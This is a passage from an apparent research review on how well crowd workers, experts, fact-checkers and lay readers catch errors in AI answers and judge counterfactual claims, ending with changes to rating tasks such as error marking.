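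| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes, long | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |

The workers' ratings imply that a long correct answer would beat a long one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts' ratings. The workers even rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, while the experts clearly preferred the short one.

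The workers mostly failed to recognise the errors, rather than noticing them but caring more about detail. Wu and Aji tested this by asking separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the workers still rated short answers with several major errors (955) about the same as short correct ones (963), while the experts gave them 787 and 1040.

Both groups preferred longer answers. Across the six kinds of answer, halving the length lowered ratings by an average of 154 points among the experts and 93 among the workers. These ratings don't clearly support Wu and Aji's description of the experts as the judges least biased towards length. The two groups differed more in how they weighed length against accuracy. Compared with a full-length correct answer, the experts rated a short correct answer 133 points lower and a full-length answer with major errors 270 points lower.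 The workers penalized shortness nearly twice as much as major errors (121 points against 66).

The experts' ratings are less certain than the workers', because some versions appeared in only 28 of the experts' comparisons. We also don't know how the experts caught the errors. They took about two minutes per comparison, and may have looked things up, read more carefully or already known that ten cups of coffee is bad advice.

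The results for the two AI judges are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 penalised major errors heavily, but it rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. When Wu and Aji had it judge only accuracy, it rated the short correct answer (1158) above even the long answer with one minor error (1120).

### How fact-checkers read

Professional fact-checkers verify claims for news organisations, often on subjects they have never studied. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten fact-checkers, ten history professors and 25 first-year Stanford students judge live websites while thinking aloud. Everyone could search the web as they normally would.

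One task was to compare articles about bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes a leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its website has an official-looking logo and a statement that the group bases its policies on the best research.

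The researchers gave two points for a specific and correct description of an organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one. For describing the College, the fact-checkers averaged 2.0 points, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both sites were reliable, and most students preferred the College.

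The historians and students tended to stay on the website and judge it by features such as its logo and domain name. The fact-checkers used **lateral reading**, leaving a page to see what others say about its source. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the College's name. He read its Wikipedia entry, which cited a newspaper report and two civil rights groups, and returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds. Fact-checkers were also more careful about which links they opened, which The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* calls "click restraint".

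This shows that skill in checking differs from knowledge of the subject. It also differs from general education, since most of the fact-checkers had only a bachelor's degree and all the historians had doctorates. Historians evaluate sources for a living, but mostly in archives, and that skill evidently didn't transfer well to websites. They did better on a disputed historical question, for which McGrew's later comparison, *Internet or Archive?*, identified successful approaches among both historians and fact-checkers.

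The fact-checkers had to judge organisations, which is only part of what a rater of AI answers does. An AI answer often names no source, so the rater has to look up the claim itself. If the answer cites a source, lateral reading can show whether the reference is real and the source trustworthy.

### Lay readers and medical answers

Most people asking for medical advice don't know enough to spot a mistake in it. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online medical service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

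In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, 96 people judged answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

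If we count the low-accuracy answers as flawed, people objected to 13% of flawed answers and 5% of sound ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5 and a very strong bias towards approval (*c* of about 1.4).

But the "low accuracy" group could include answers that no physician had called inaccurate, such as one that three physicians rated "maybe" accurate and the fourth rated accurate. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six others, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Lay readers who thought the two were equally valid therefore agreed with these six. Lay readers rarely objected to anything, which is stronger evidence that they misjudged the answers.

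Lay readers did better in a more recent survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. On average, people disagreed that the advice was accurate for 58% of the inaccurate answers and 14% of the accurate ones, which implies a d′ of about 1.3. Still, 36% accepted one inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision.

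Each person saw two accurate answers and one inaccurate answer about every complaint, so comparing them may have helped people spot the inaccurate one. The researchers, not clinicians, decided which answers were accurate. In another experiment, *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, people also trusted accurate answers more than inaccurate ones, but those who said they depended more on AI were worse at telling the two apart.

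### When experts and lay people rate the same answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to 30 health questions from Reddit. None of the raters knew which model had written which answer. The physicians clearly distinguished between the models and rated GPT-5's answers the most accurate, while the lay people rated all three models about equally.

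However, the physicians scored qualities such as medical accuracy, while the lay people scored how trustworthy, clear and practical the answers were. Three answers can be equally clear but differ in accuracy. The physicians also almost never marked a fact as invented, so the experiment shows little about who catches false statements.

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller comparison in which three specialists and three patients rated the accuracy of answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease. The raters did not know whether an answer came from doctors or from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The specialists rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while the patients favored ChatGPT's. With three people in each group, a single unusual rater could have produced much of the difference.

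Raters with more expertise don't always find more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. All three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, and their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha 0.94). But the beginner found wrong facts in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%, and agreement on wrong facts was much lower (alpha 0.49). Raters can therefore agree almost completely about which answer is better and still disagree about which facts are wrong.

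In law, lay people and experts both tend to prefer AI answers, though they were tested in separate experiments. Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, found that lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's. This trust may not be misplaced, because law professors have since made a similar choice. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, 16 professors compared anonymous answers to students' contract law questions and chose the AI's answer over a colleague's 75% of the time.

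Salinas et al. (2026) asked the professors which answer they would rather give a student, so the professors' preference isn't a fact-check either. Some of the questions had answers that could be checked against the law, but others were about hypothetical cases or policy, where the strength of the argument matters more.

### What physicians miss and disagree about

HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical AI, provides by far the most evidence on how physicians grade AI answers. Physicians judged whether answers met criteria such as asking for missing information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

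Physicians gave favourable verdicts 77% of the time. Two physicians approving at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is slightly below 0.4. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% came from particular cases or from chance.

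Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Most of the criteria concerned what a good answer should do, so two physicians could disagree about an answer without either getting a fact wrong.

Borgohain and Mariathas did not find that physicians agreed more within their own specialty. They had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

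A successor, HealthBench Professional, has a more thorough review process. At least three physicians judged each example over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate medical AI, compares the benchmark's criteria with official treatment guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in the guidelines, 67 had none and 28 contradicted them.

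Mistakes by an AI model could account for all 28, because the model made most of the comparisons and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 criteria. Those 28 therefore may not be factual errors that several physicians had missed.

AI judges have also improved since Wu and Aji's experiment. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that on the original HealthBench, Google's Gemma-4-31B agreed with individual physicians' verdicts slightly better than other physicians did, scoring 0.698 out of 1 against their 0.672. These scores measure agreement, so the model could share the physicians' mistakes.

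Hidden test items give a better measure of what specialists miss. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge checked claims from long AI research reports. A quarter of the claims were test items with known answers, and four in five of those were false, mostly because the researchers had altered a real sentence. The paper concludes that experts working without help are unreliable at this task. When the researchers later revealed the test items, the specialists confirmed that the items were sound, so they could apparently recognise the errors once someone pointed them out.

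### Knowing the fact, deciding to check and knowing how

Knowing the fact is the quickest way to catch an error. Wineburg and McGrew cite a 2011 experiment in which people who knew more about cars were better at finding errors in Wikipedia. But knowledge helps only within its own field, and even experts can overlook an error about something they know, as the Moses illusion shows.

People who don't know a fact have to decide to check it. In an interview with Education Week (2021), Wineburg described a test in which 3,000 high-school students with live internet access evaluated a website that rejected the scientific consensus on climate change. A search for the group behind the site shows that the oil company Exxon funds it, but 92% of the students never made the connection. Wineburg said this was because they stayed on the original site. The search was easy, so most who failed probably didn't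 try it.

Adults with more at stake don't always check either. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how Reddit users verify legal advice from AI and found that only a minority compared answers from several models. Even that check fails if the models make the same mistake. Hosking and colleagues advised their workers to look things up, but the workers still missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

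People who decide to check a fact also need to know how. According to Stanford News (2017), even the historians and students who left the original website often searched badly, for example by not putting quotation marks around an exact phrase.

A simple formula shows how the three causes combine. Let *k* be the share of errors a rater recognises from memory, *q* the share of the remaining ones they decide to check, and *s* the share of those checks that succeed:

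errors caught = *k* + (1 − *k*)*qs*

Suppose an untrained rater recognises 10% of the errors in a text, looks up 10% of the rest, and catches the error in half of those checks. That rater catches about 15% of all errors. A specialist who looks things up just as rarely, and with the same success, but recognises 70% of the errors in their own field catches about 72% there. In a field where they know as little as the untrained rater, they catch only about 15%. A fact-checker who recognises 10% of the errors in either field, but looks up 90% of the rest and succeeds in 90% of those checks, catches about 83% in both.

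These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer who hires specialists should match them to the subject, and why teaching people to search better achieves little if they rarely check. With *q* at 10%, even perfect searching would raise the untrained rater's total only from about 15% to 19%. The formula also applies only when there is a record to find, and most claims about what would have happened have none.

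## Who can judge a claim about what would have happened?

People are good at judging what would have happened when they know the rules that link cause and effect in the case. Two doctoral students in causal inference solved nearly 98% of a set of "what if" puzzles that stated every rule. In history and politics, experts disagree about the rules, and they tend to accept claims that events nearly turned out differently only when those claims suit their theories. Untrained people often judge a claim by how easily they can imagine the alternative.

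### Why nobody can look it up

The Titanic answer claims that the ship would have missed the iceberg if the lookouts had had binoculars, but no record can settle this. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Tetlock (2015) called counterfactual history the "elusive control groups" of policy debates.

Even a perfect experiment can't always settle a claim about what would have happened to one person. Suppose 100 patients take a drug, 100 similar patients don't, and in each group 50 recover and 50 die. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Both would produce the same numbers. Anna took the drug and recovered. If the drug does nothing, she would have recovered without it, but if it cures some people and kills others, it saved her life. A larger trial wouldn't show which is true, because nobody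 can both take the drug and not take it.

Some guesses about the past look as speculative as claims about what would have happened, but they concern what did happen, so documents can prove them wrong. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a historian who concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940. Later archival finds showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades.

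### What would make the claim true

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that we judge a claim about what would have happened by imagining the world most like ours in which the "if" part is true. The claim is true if the "then" part is also true in that world. In 1973, David Lewis dropped the assumption that there is always a single world most like ours. On his account, the claim is true if some world where both parts are true is more like ours than any world where the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false.

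The two accounts differ when several worlds tie as the closest. If nobody tossed a coin, worlds where it was tossed and landed heads are as close as worlds where it landed tails. Lewis therefore counts the claim "if I had tossed it, it would have landed heads" as false, while Stalnaker counts it as neither true nor false. Both would allow that the coin *might* have landed heads. A rater can therefore reasonably mark down an answer that says "would" when its reasons support only "might".

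"Closest" can't just mean "most similar overall", as Kit Fine showed in 1975 with the claim that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. A world where the button jams is far more like ours than a world in ruins, yet hardly anyone thinks this refutes the claim. Lewis answered that the past and the laws of nature count for most, and that a rough resemblance afterwards counts for little. In practice, this means changing just enough to make the "if" part true and then letting events follow the usual laws.

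A far-fetched exception therefore doesn't refute a counterfactual claim. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" may be true of a dry match, even though a soaked match wouldn't light. The match was in fact dry, so worlds where it was soaked are farther from ours.

### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this idea into a calculation. Suppose a pupil's improvement in a test, *Y*, depends on hours of tutoring, *X*, and on everything else about the pupil, *U*:

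*Y* = 2*X* + *U*

The pupil had three hours of tutoring and gained 8 points. How much would the pupil have gained with five hours?

1. Abduction: use what happened to work out the background. Since 8 = 2 × 3 + *U*, *U* is 2.
2. Action: set *X* to 5 and leave *U* alone.
3. Prediction: calculate the result, which is 2 × 5 + 2 = 12.

A rater who forgets *U* answers 10. If *U* averages zero across pupils, 10 is what pupils with five hours of tutoring gain on average, so the rater has answered a question about pupils in general. The rater has ignored the fact that this pupil did 2 points better than expected from the tutoring alone.

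The answer of 12 depends on *U* staying the same. *Counterfactuals for the Future* notes that such an assumption about background factors often goes unstated. It is reasonable if *U* is the pupil's talent, and much less so if *U* is luck on the day of the test. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) expresses the assumption as a correlation, ρ, between a person's outcome in the two situations. In the tutoring example, the average gains are 6 points with three hours and 10 with five. If the two gains follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread, the best estimate for this pupil is

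10 + ρ(8 − 6)

With ρ = 1 this gives 12, and with ρ = 0 it gives 10. According to the paper, many common statistical methods amount to choosing one of these extremes, and values in between give substantially better predictions. But nobody can measure ρ directly, for the same reason that the drug trial couldn't settle what happened to Anna. Someone has to argue for a plausible range, and a rater has to judge that argument.

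### What comes easily to mind

Most people judging an essay have no equation for calculating what would have happened. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested in 1982 that people instead judge how likely an alternative was by how easily they can imagine it. They called this the **simulation heuristic**.

In one story, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. When asked who would be more upset, 96% of people chose Mr Tees. Both men had expected to miss their flights and both did, but it is easier to imagine saving five minutes than thirty.

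In another story, a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him. Some people read that Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and others that he had taken his usual route but left work early. Both groups then completed the family's thought, "If only…". About half of those who read about the unusual route imagined him taking a different one, compared with about one in eight of the others. The route was equally necessary for the accident in both versions, but people preferred to change whatever was unusual.

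The missing binoculars on the Titanic are this kind of detail, because it is easy to imagine them having been there. Ships of the time normally kept up their speed near ice in clear weather, so a reader may not think of slowing the ship down, although that might have done more to prevent the collision. The binoculars claim may therefore seem more convincing than it should. This is an inference, because Kahneman and Tversky asked about regret and "if only" thoughts, not about whether a written claim was true.

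Imagined alternatives can also make people more lenient about falsehoods. In three experiments published in 2018, with 2,783 participants in total, the psychologist Daniel Effron showed people false political statements, such as that more people attended Donald Trump's inauguration than Barack Obama's. Some participants first considered how the statement could have been true, for example if the weather had been better. They judged it less unethical to tell the falsehood than the others did, but the effect was smaller and less reliable when the falsehood didn't suit their politics, partly because they doubted the alternative.

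These people understood the facts and were judging how wrong it was to tell a falsehood, not whether the statement was false. But in many rating tasks, raters give one overall score, which leaves room for the same leniency. A rater who likes an answer's conclusion may forgive a wrong figure because it could easily have been right.

### Which sentence changed the AI's next one?

AI reasoning traces can raise trust without helping people judge the AI's answers. They also give researchers counterfactual claims that have definite answers. When we read one sentence in a trace as leading to another, we tend to assume that the model would have written something different without the earlier sentence. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people can identify these connections.

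The researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 easy arithmetic problems, and split each trace into sentences. Then they deleted one sentence and had the model write a later sentence again. The models always chose the most probable next word, so chance could not cause a difference. An AI judge rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a change and scores of 8 or more as no change, and left out anything in between. They checked 200 of the judge's ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

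In the test, people saw a problem, the trace so far and a target sentence. They had to choose the one sentence, out of four marked earlier ones, that would change the target if deleted. As a hint, they saw the beginning of what the model wrote in place of the target. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each answered 50 questions for £11 an hour, with a bonus for the top half.

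Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a scientific or technical background scored 28% and the rest 30%. Neither a master's degree, familiarity with reasoning traces, nor frequent use of AI made a significant difference. The median time was 44 seconds a question, and people who took longer on a question did no better on it. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

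So education didn't help, but everyone in the experiment had a degree. The results can't show how people without one would do.

One question shows why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four options, the right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model starts planning instead, with "So first, maybe I should find". Another option looks like the obvious source because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it makes no difference, presumably because the distance is also in the original problem.

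A reader who chose the restatement had understood the text, because the restatement does support the target sentence. The deletion test misses that support because the same information appears elsewhere. Philosophers discuss the same problem with the example of two people who throw stones at a window at the same moment. The window would still break if either stone were taken away, but it would be odd to conclude that neither stone helped break it.

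People did better when logic and the deletion test pointed to the same sentence. In a problem about a dance class, the target was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and most participants correctly chose "Let me calculate 25% of 16."

Accuracy was also higher for traces written by DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than for those written by Qwen3 (20.9%). The Qwen3 figure is below chance, so sensible reading may have led people away from the right answers. But each model had only about 25 questions, so a few odd ones could account for much of the gap.

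The experiment is therefore better evidence that models use text in ways readers don't expect than it is evidence that people read badly. Levy and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the models, but they also suggest that expertise in logic or critical thinking wouldn't help, which their results don't establish. They didn't recruit researchers who study how language models work, or test whether people improve after practice in which they are shown the answers. A rater can still judge whether one step in a trace supports the next, but shouldn't assume that the model relied on that step.

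### Editing the prompt and running it again

We can't sail the Titanic again, but we can change an AI model's prompt and see what happens. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of odd AI behaviour this way. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11.

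The names "max" and "min" may have caused the model's mistake. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced them with "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. That is strong evidence that other names would have prevented most of the errors.

An AI agent found such behaviours and tested possible causes, for roughly $1 to $2 each. The researchers then turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims came from explanations the agent had chosen to test, so they were too plausible for a rater to dismiss just by reading them.

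Other AI models had to predict which claims were true without running the edits. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve their predictions. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well human raters, expert or not, would do.

The result for Gemma also measures how often it makes the mistake. It doesn't show whether one particular wrong answer would have been right with different names, because the model's answers vary at random even when the prompt stays the same. Those random choices correspond to *U* in Pearl's equation. Levy and colleagues removed the randomness, so they could say what would have happened to a single sentence.

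The wording of a claim also matters, because an edit such as "change the athlete to a musician" can be made in many ways. When a second agent made the edits from their descriptions, about a tenth of the results did not hold up, and the researchers dropped those claims.

### Six questions for a historical claim

A rater can check whether a claim about what would have happened is carefully reasoned, even though nobody can rerun history to test it. Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for this in 1996. The table applies them to the claim about the binoculars.

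| Criterion | Question | The binoculars claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | What exactly changes, and what is supposed to follow? | The lookouts have one pair of binoculars, and the ship doesn't touch the iceberg. |
| Logical consistency | Which links connect the two, and do they fit together? | A lookout must be using the binoculars, and pointing them the right way, before he sees anything. |
| Historical consistency | Does the claim change as few known facts as possible? | Yes. The lookouts had a pair on the trip from Belfast to Southampton. |
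| Consistency with theory | Do the links agree with well-established theory? | Partly. Binoculars magnify, but they also narrow the field of view. |
| Consistency with statistics | Do the links agree with how often such things happen? | This needs figures on how far away lookouts saw ice at night with and without binoculars. |
| Projectability | What else should be true if the links hold, and is it? | Ships that gave lookouts binoculars should have reported ice from farther away on similar nights. |

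The claim does well on clarity and on historical consistency, a criterion that resembles Lewis's demand for a close world. Its weak point is the link between having binoculars and seeing the iceberg sooner. Frederick Fleet, the lookout who spotted the iceberg, told the US Senate inquiry that with binoculars he would have seen it soon enough to get out of the way. The explorer Ernest Shackleton told the British inquiry that he didn't believe in lookouts having binoculars at all. If lookouts find objects with the naked eye and use binoculars only to identify them, Fleet would not have seen the iceberg any sooner with binoculars.

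Tests with the Titanic's sister ship, the Olympic, suggested that the Titanic covered about 466 yards in the 37 seconds it took to turn as far as it did. To get ten more seconds of warning at that speed, the crew would have had to see the iceberg about 126 yards farther away. That distance isn't absurd, so the evidence supports saying that the ship might have missed the iceberg, but not that it would have.

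Projectability takes the most work to apply, but it can turn part of an untestable claim into a testable one. For historical arguments in general, Gill and colleagues similarly recommend that historians write down what they expect closed archives to contain, and how confident they are, before the archives open. The documents can then show that a link in the argument was wrong, though they still can't show what would have happened.

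The criteria don't tell a rater which theories are well established, and that is often what experts disagree about.

### Experts and near-misses

In 1998, Tetlock published two studies of how professional observers of world politics react to near-misses, moments when a small change would have sent history in another direction. In one study, the experts tended to reject near-misses that threatened their preferred explanation of the past, a defence Tetlock called "I was not almost wrong". For example, someone who believes that nuclear deterrence prevented war between the United States and the Soviet Union has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly led to one.

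In the other study, which concerned failed forecasts, the experts welcomed near-misses because these let them say "I was almost right". An expert who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, in which 50.6% voted against leaving. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who disliked ambiguity and preferred simple explanations.

Either reply may be correct in a particular case, and the Quebec vote was in fact close. But many experts held a claimed near-miss to a higher standard when it was inconvenient, and that pattern suggests bias. Knowledge of the subject makes this easier, because an expert knows more reasons why a small change would have had no effect, or why other forces would have led to much the same outcome anyway. A rater may find such a defence well informed and still have no way to tell whether it is right.

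But experts who are more open to alternatives can be swayed by imagining them in detail. In 2001, Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow reported experiments in which experts estimated how likely the Cuban missile crisis had been to end peacefully or violently. Experts who first considered the possible violent endings in detail gave violence a higher probability. If anything, open-minded experts shifted their estimates more than the others did.

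Suppose, for example, that an expert gives a 20% chance to "the crisis ends in fighting". The fighting could be nuclear or conventional, and it could stay in the Caribbean or spread, so there are four possibilities. If the expert considers each one separately, finds it easy to imagine and gives it 8%, the total is 32%, even though the four together are the same event.

The two totals can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is closer to the truth. People who know how a crisis ended tend to see the ending as inevitable, so some of the increase may have corrected that mistake. The result does show that trained people also use the simulation heuristic.

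Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, analysed the reasons people gave for their predictions in tournaments that scored forecasts against real events. The more accurate forecasters more often weighed opposing views and compared the case with similar ones. In one set of tournaments, accuracy had a correlation of 0.28 with weighing opposing views and 0.32 with using comparison cases. These correlations are moderate, and part of the link may come from effort, since longer explanations also went with better forecasts.

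*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that forecasters who turn out to be wrong can still say the event almost happened or will happen eventually. But a forecaster who keeps losing to rivals comes under growing pressure to admit mistakes. Historians arguing about what would have happened in 1962 never face that pressure, because no outcome can show which of them is right.

### Puzzles and worlds with a known answer

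*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a test for AI models, removes the dispute over rules by stating them. Its 1,200 yes/no questions are about invented events with nonsense names, so real-world knowledge doesn't help. A simple question might state that Kelp causes Ziklo and Ziklo causes a third event, then ask whether the third event would occur without Kelp. Harder questions involve up to nine events, several causes acting together, or two changes at once. The solution follows Pearl's steps.

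Two PhD students with expertise in causal inference answered 200 of the questions in four hours and averaged 97.75%. If both answered all 200, they made nine mistakes between them. They agreed on about 95% of the answers and disagreed on roughly ten, so they must rarely have made the same mistake. Discussing the disagreements could therefore have fixed most of the errors.

The students also had practice examples, written guidelines and a discussion of standards before they began. No untrained people took the test, so the score may be due as much to this preparation as to doctoral training. The result shows that people can reason about counterfactuals very accurately when someone gives them the causal model. The hard part of judging the binoculars claim is telling whether the model is right, which the test didn't measure.

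A simulated world has fixed rules, like a puzzle, but as with history, the people judging the claims don't know everything that determines the outcome. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used such worlds in a programme called FOCUS, in which, it says, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that counterfactual claims are often the basis for lessons about the future, for instance when a review concludes that analysts would have avoided a failure if they had checked their assumptions.

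The fullest public account of the results is Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions*, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, after the first round and before any research paper had appeared. Four competing teams read a long report on one run of a simulation, then estimated what would have happened after a particular change. One question was whether the Inca, who had become the strongest power in a game of Civilization V, would still have done so if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could run the game many times with and without the river.

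| Team | Accuracy compared with the students |
|---|---|
| Thirty "superforecasters", chosen for their record in earlier tournaments | 0.6 standard deviations better |
| Members of the public who had passed ability and personality tests, using an eight-step method | 0.37 standard deviations better |
| A team from the research firm Charles River Analytics | About the same |
| Students training to be intelligence analysts | (control group) |

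The superforecasters weren't specialists in the simulated worlds. Two of those Quartz interviewed, retired pharmacist Elaine Rich and economics student Ezra Karger, had never played Civilization. Karger began by counting how often different outcomes occurred in 50 practice games, and Rich began by condensing a 57-page report to about 200 words. They then looked for specific reasons the missing river would matter.

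Epidemiologists volunteered to advise the superforecasters on a simulated epidemic. Their own predictions were "way off", according to one of the researchers, although they knew the type of model behind the simulation. Quartz doesn't report how many epidemiologists there were or what they scored. The task was also awkward, since the forecasters had data from only one county and had to predict what closing schools would have done across a whole island. Rich and Karger said talking to the epidemiologists had helped a lot, and their team made the most accurate predictions about the epidemic. Subject knowledge apparently helped people more if they had practice turning it into probabilities.

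These comparisons can't isolate the effect of that practice. The superforecasters had been selected for success, worked as a team and had years of experience with scored predictions. The members of the public had passed tests and followed a structured method. Still, the public team's result suggests that people without a professional background can judge counterfactual questions better than students training for the work.

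Karger later helped build a similar test for AI models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and let the game continue. In a later version, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated epidemic 1,000 times for each question about how many people would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine.

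All 24 forecasters in that version were AI models. When there was no vaccine, a standard set of epidemic equations, started from the figures in the report, gave better forecasts than 17 of them. The equations contained no general knowledge, but they closely matched how the disease spread in the simulation.

### When expertise pays off

A good causal model and regular feedback seem to make expertise useful here. The students who took CounterBench had the model, and the superforecasters had years of feedback. Tetlock's experts on world politics had deep knowledge, but no agreed model and no results to check their claims against, and they often used their knowledge to defend what they already believed. The right kind of expert to hire therefore depends on the claim. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge would have held with thicker cables. But if an answer asserts that a war would not have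 started under another president, a developer would learn more from two historians with opposing theories than from two who agree.

Specialists can still contribute. Tetlock became known for finding that experts struggled to forecast better than attentive newspaper readers, but in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* he says that this doesn't justify ignoring them.

Few studies have given experts and untrained people the same counterfactual claims. Chen and colleagues tested only experts, Levy and colleagues recruited from the general public, and Tetlock's two 1998 studies used professionals. FOCUS comes closest, but its participants made their own estimates instead of rating claims that someone else had written. A persuasive paragraph about the dried-up river might have swayed them where a bare question did not. Lee and colleagues also tested ten people on questions about their simulated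 worlds, but these were ordinary forecasts with no hypothetical condition. The ten did about as well as someone spreading their guesses evenly over every possible outcome.

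## Which changes to the rating task reduce these errors?

The most promising changes make people judge a text piece by piece, or give them evidence they can check. Warnings and extra reading time do little. Adding raters averages out careless errors, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters make.

Two changes already described take little time or money. Workers rated GPT-2's weak stories lower when they saw them beside human-written ones, and raters given a scale that included "kinda right" reported objections that a yes/no question had hidden. Other changes take more time or money, or have an AI do part of the job.

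### Marking errors instead of giving a score

A rater who has to highlight each fault and say how serious it is can't mark a text down just because it sounds odd. Freitag, Foster and colleagues tried this in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), using translations from a 2020 competition. Each text had ten translations, two or three of them by people. For each language pair, six professional translators highlighted up to five errors in each segment, which was usually a sentence. A segment lost 5 points for each major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 25 if it was too garbled to analyse.

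The competition's official ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, came from crowd workers for Chinese–English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English–German. The official English–German ranking agreed only weakly with the one from error marking, and the official Chinese–English ranking tended toward the opposite order. Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the translations from 0 to 6. The table shows where each method ranked the human translations.

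| Human translation | Official rating | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English–German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English–German, heavily reworded | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese–English, A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese–English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

The professionals ranked the human translations first whether or not they marked errors, so most of the change in the rankings seems to come from hiring professionals. The official Chinese–English raters also compared each translation with an English reference version instead of the Chinese original, which put them at a disadvantage unrelated to the scale.

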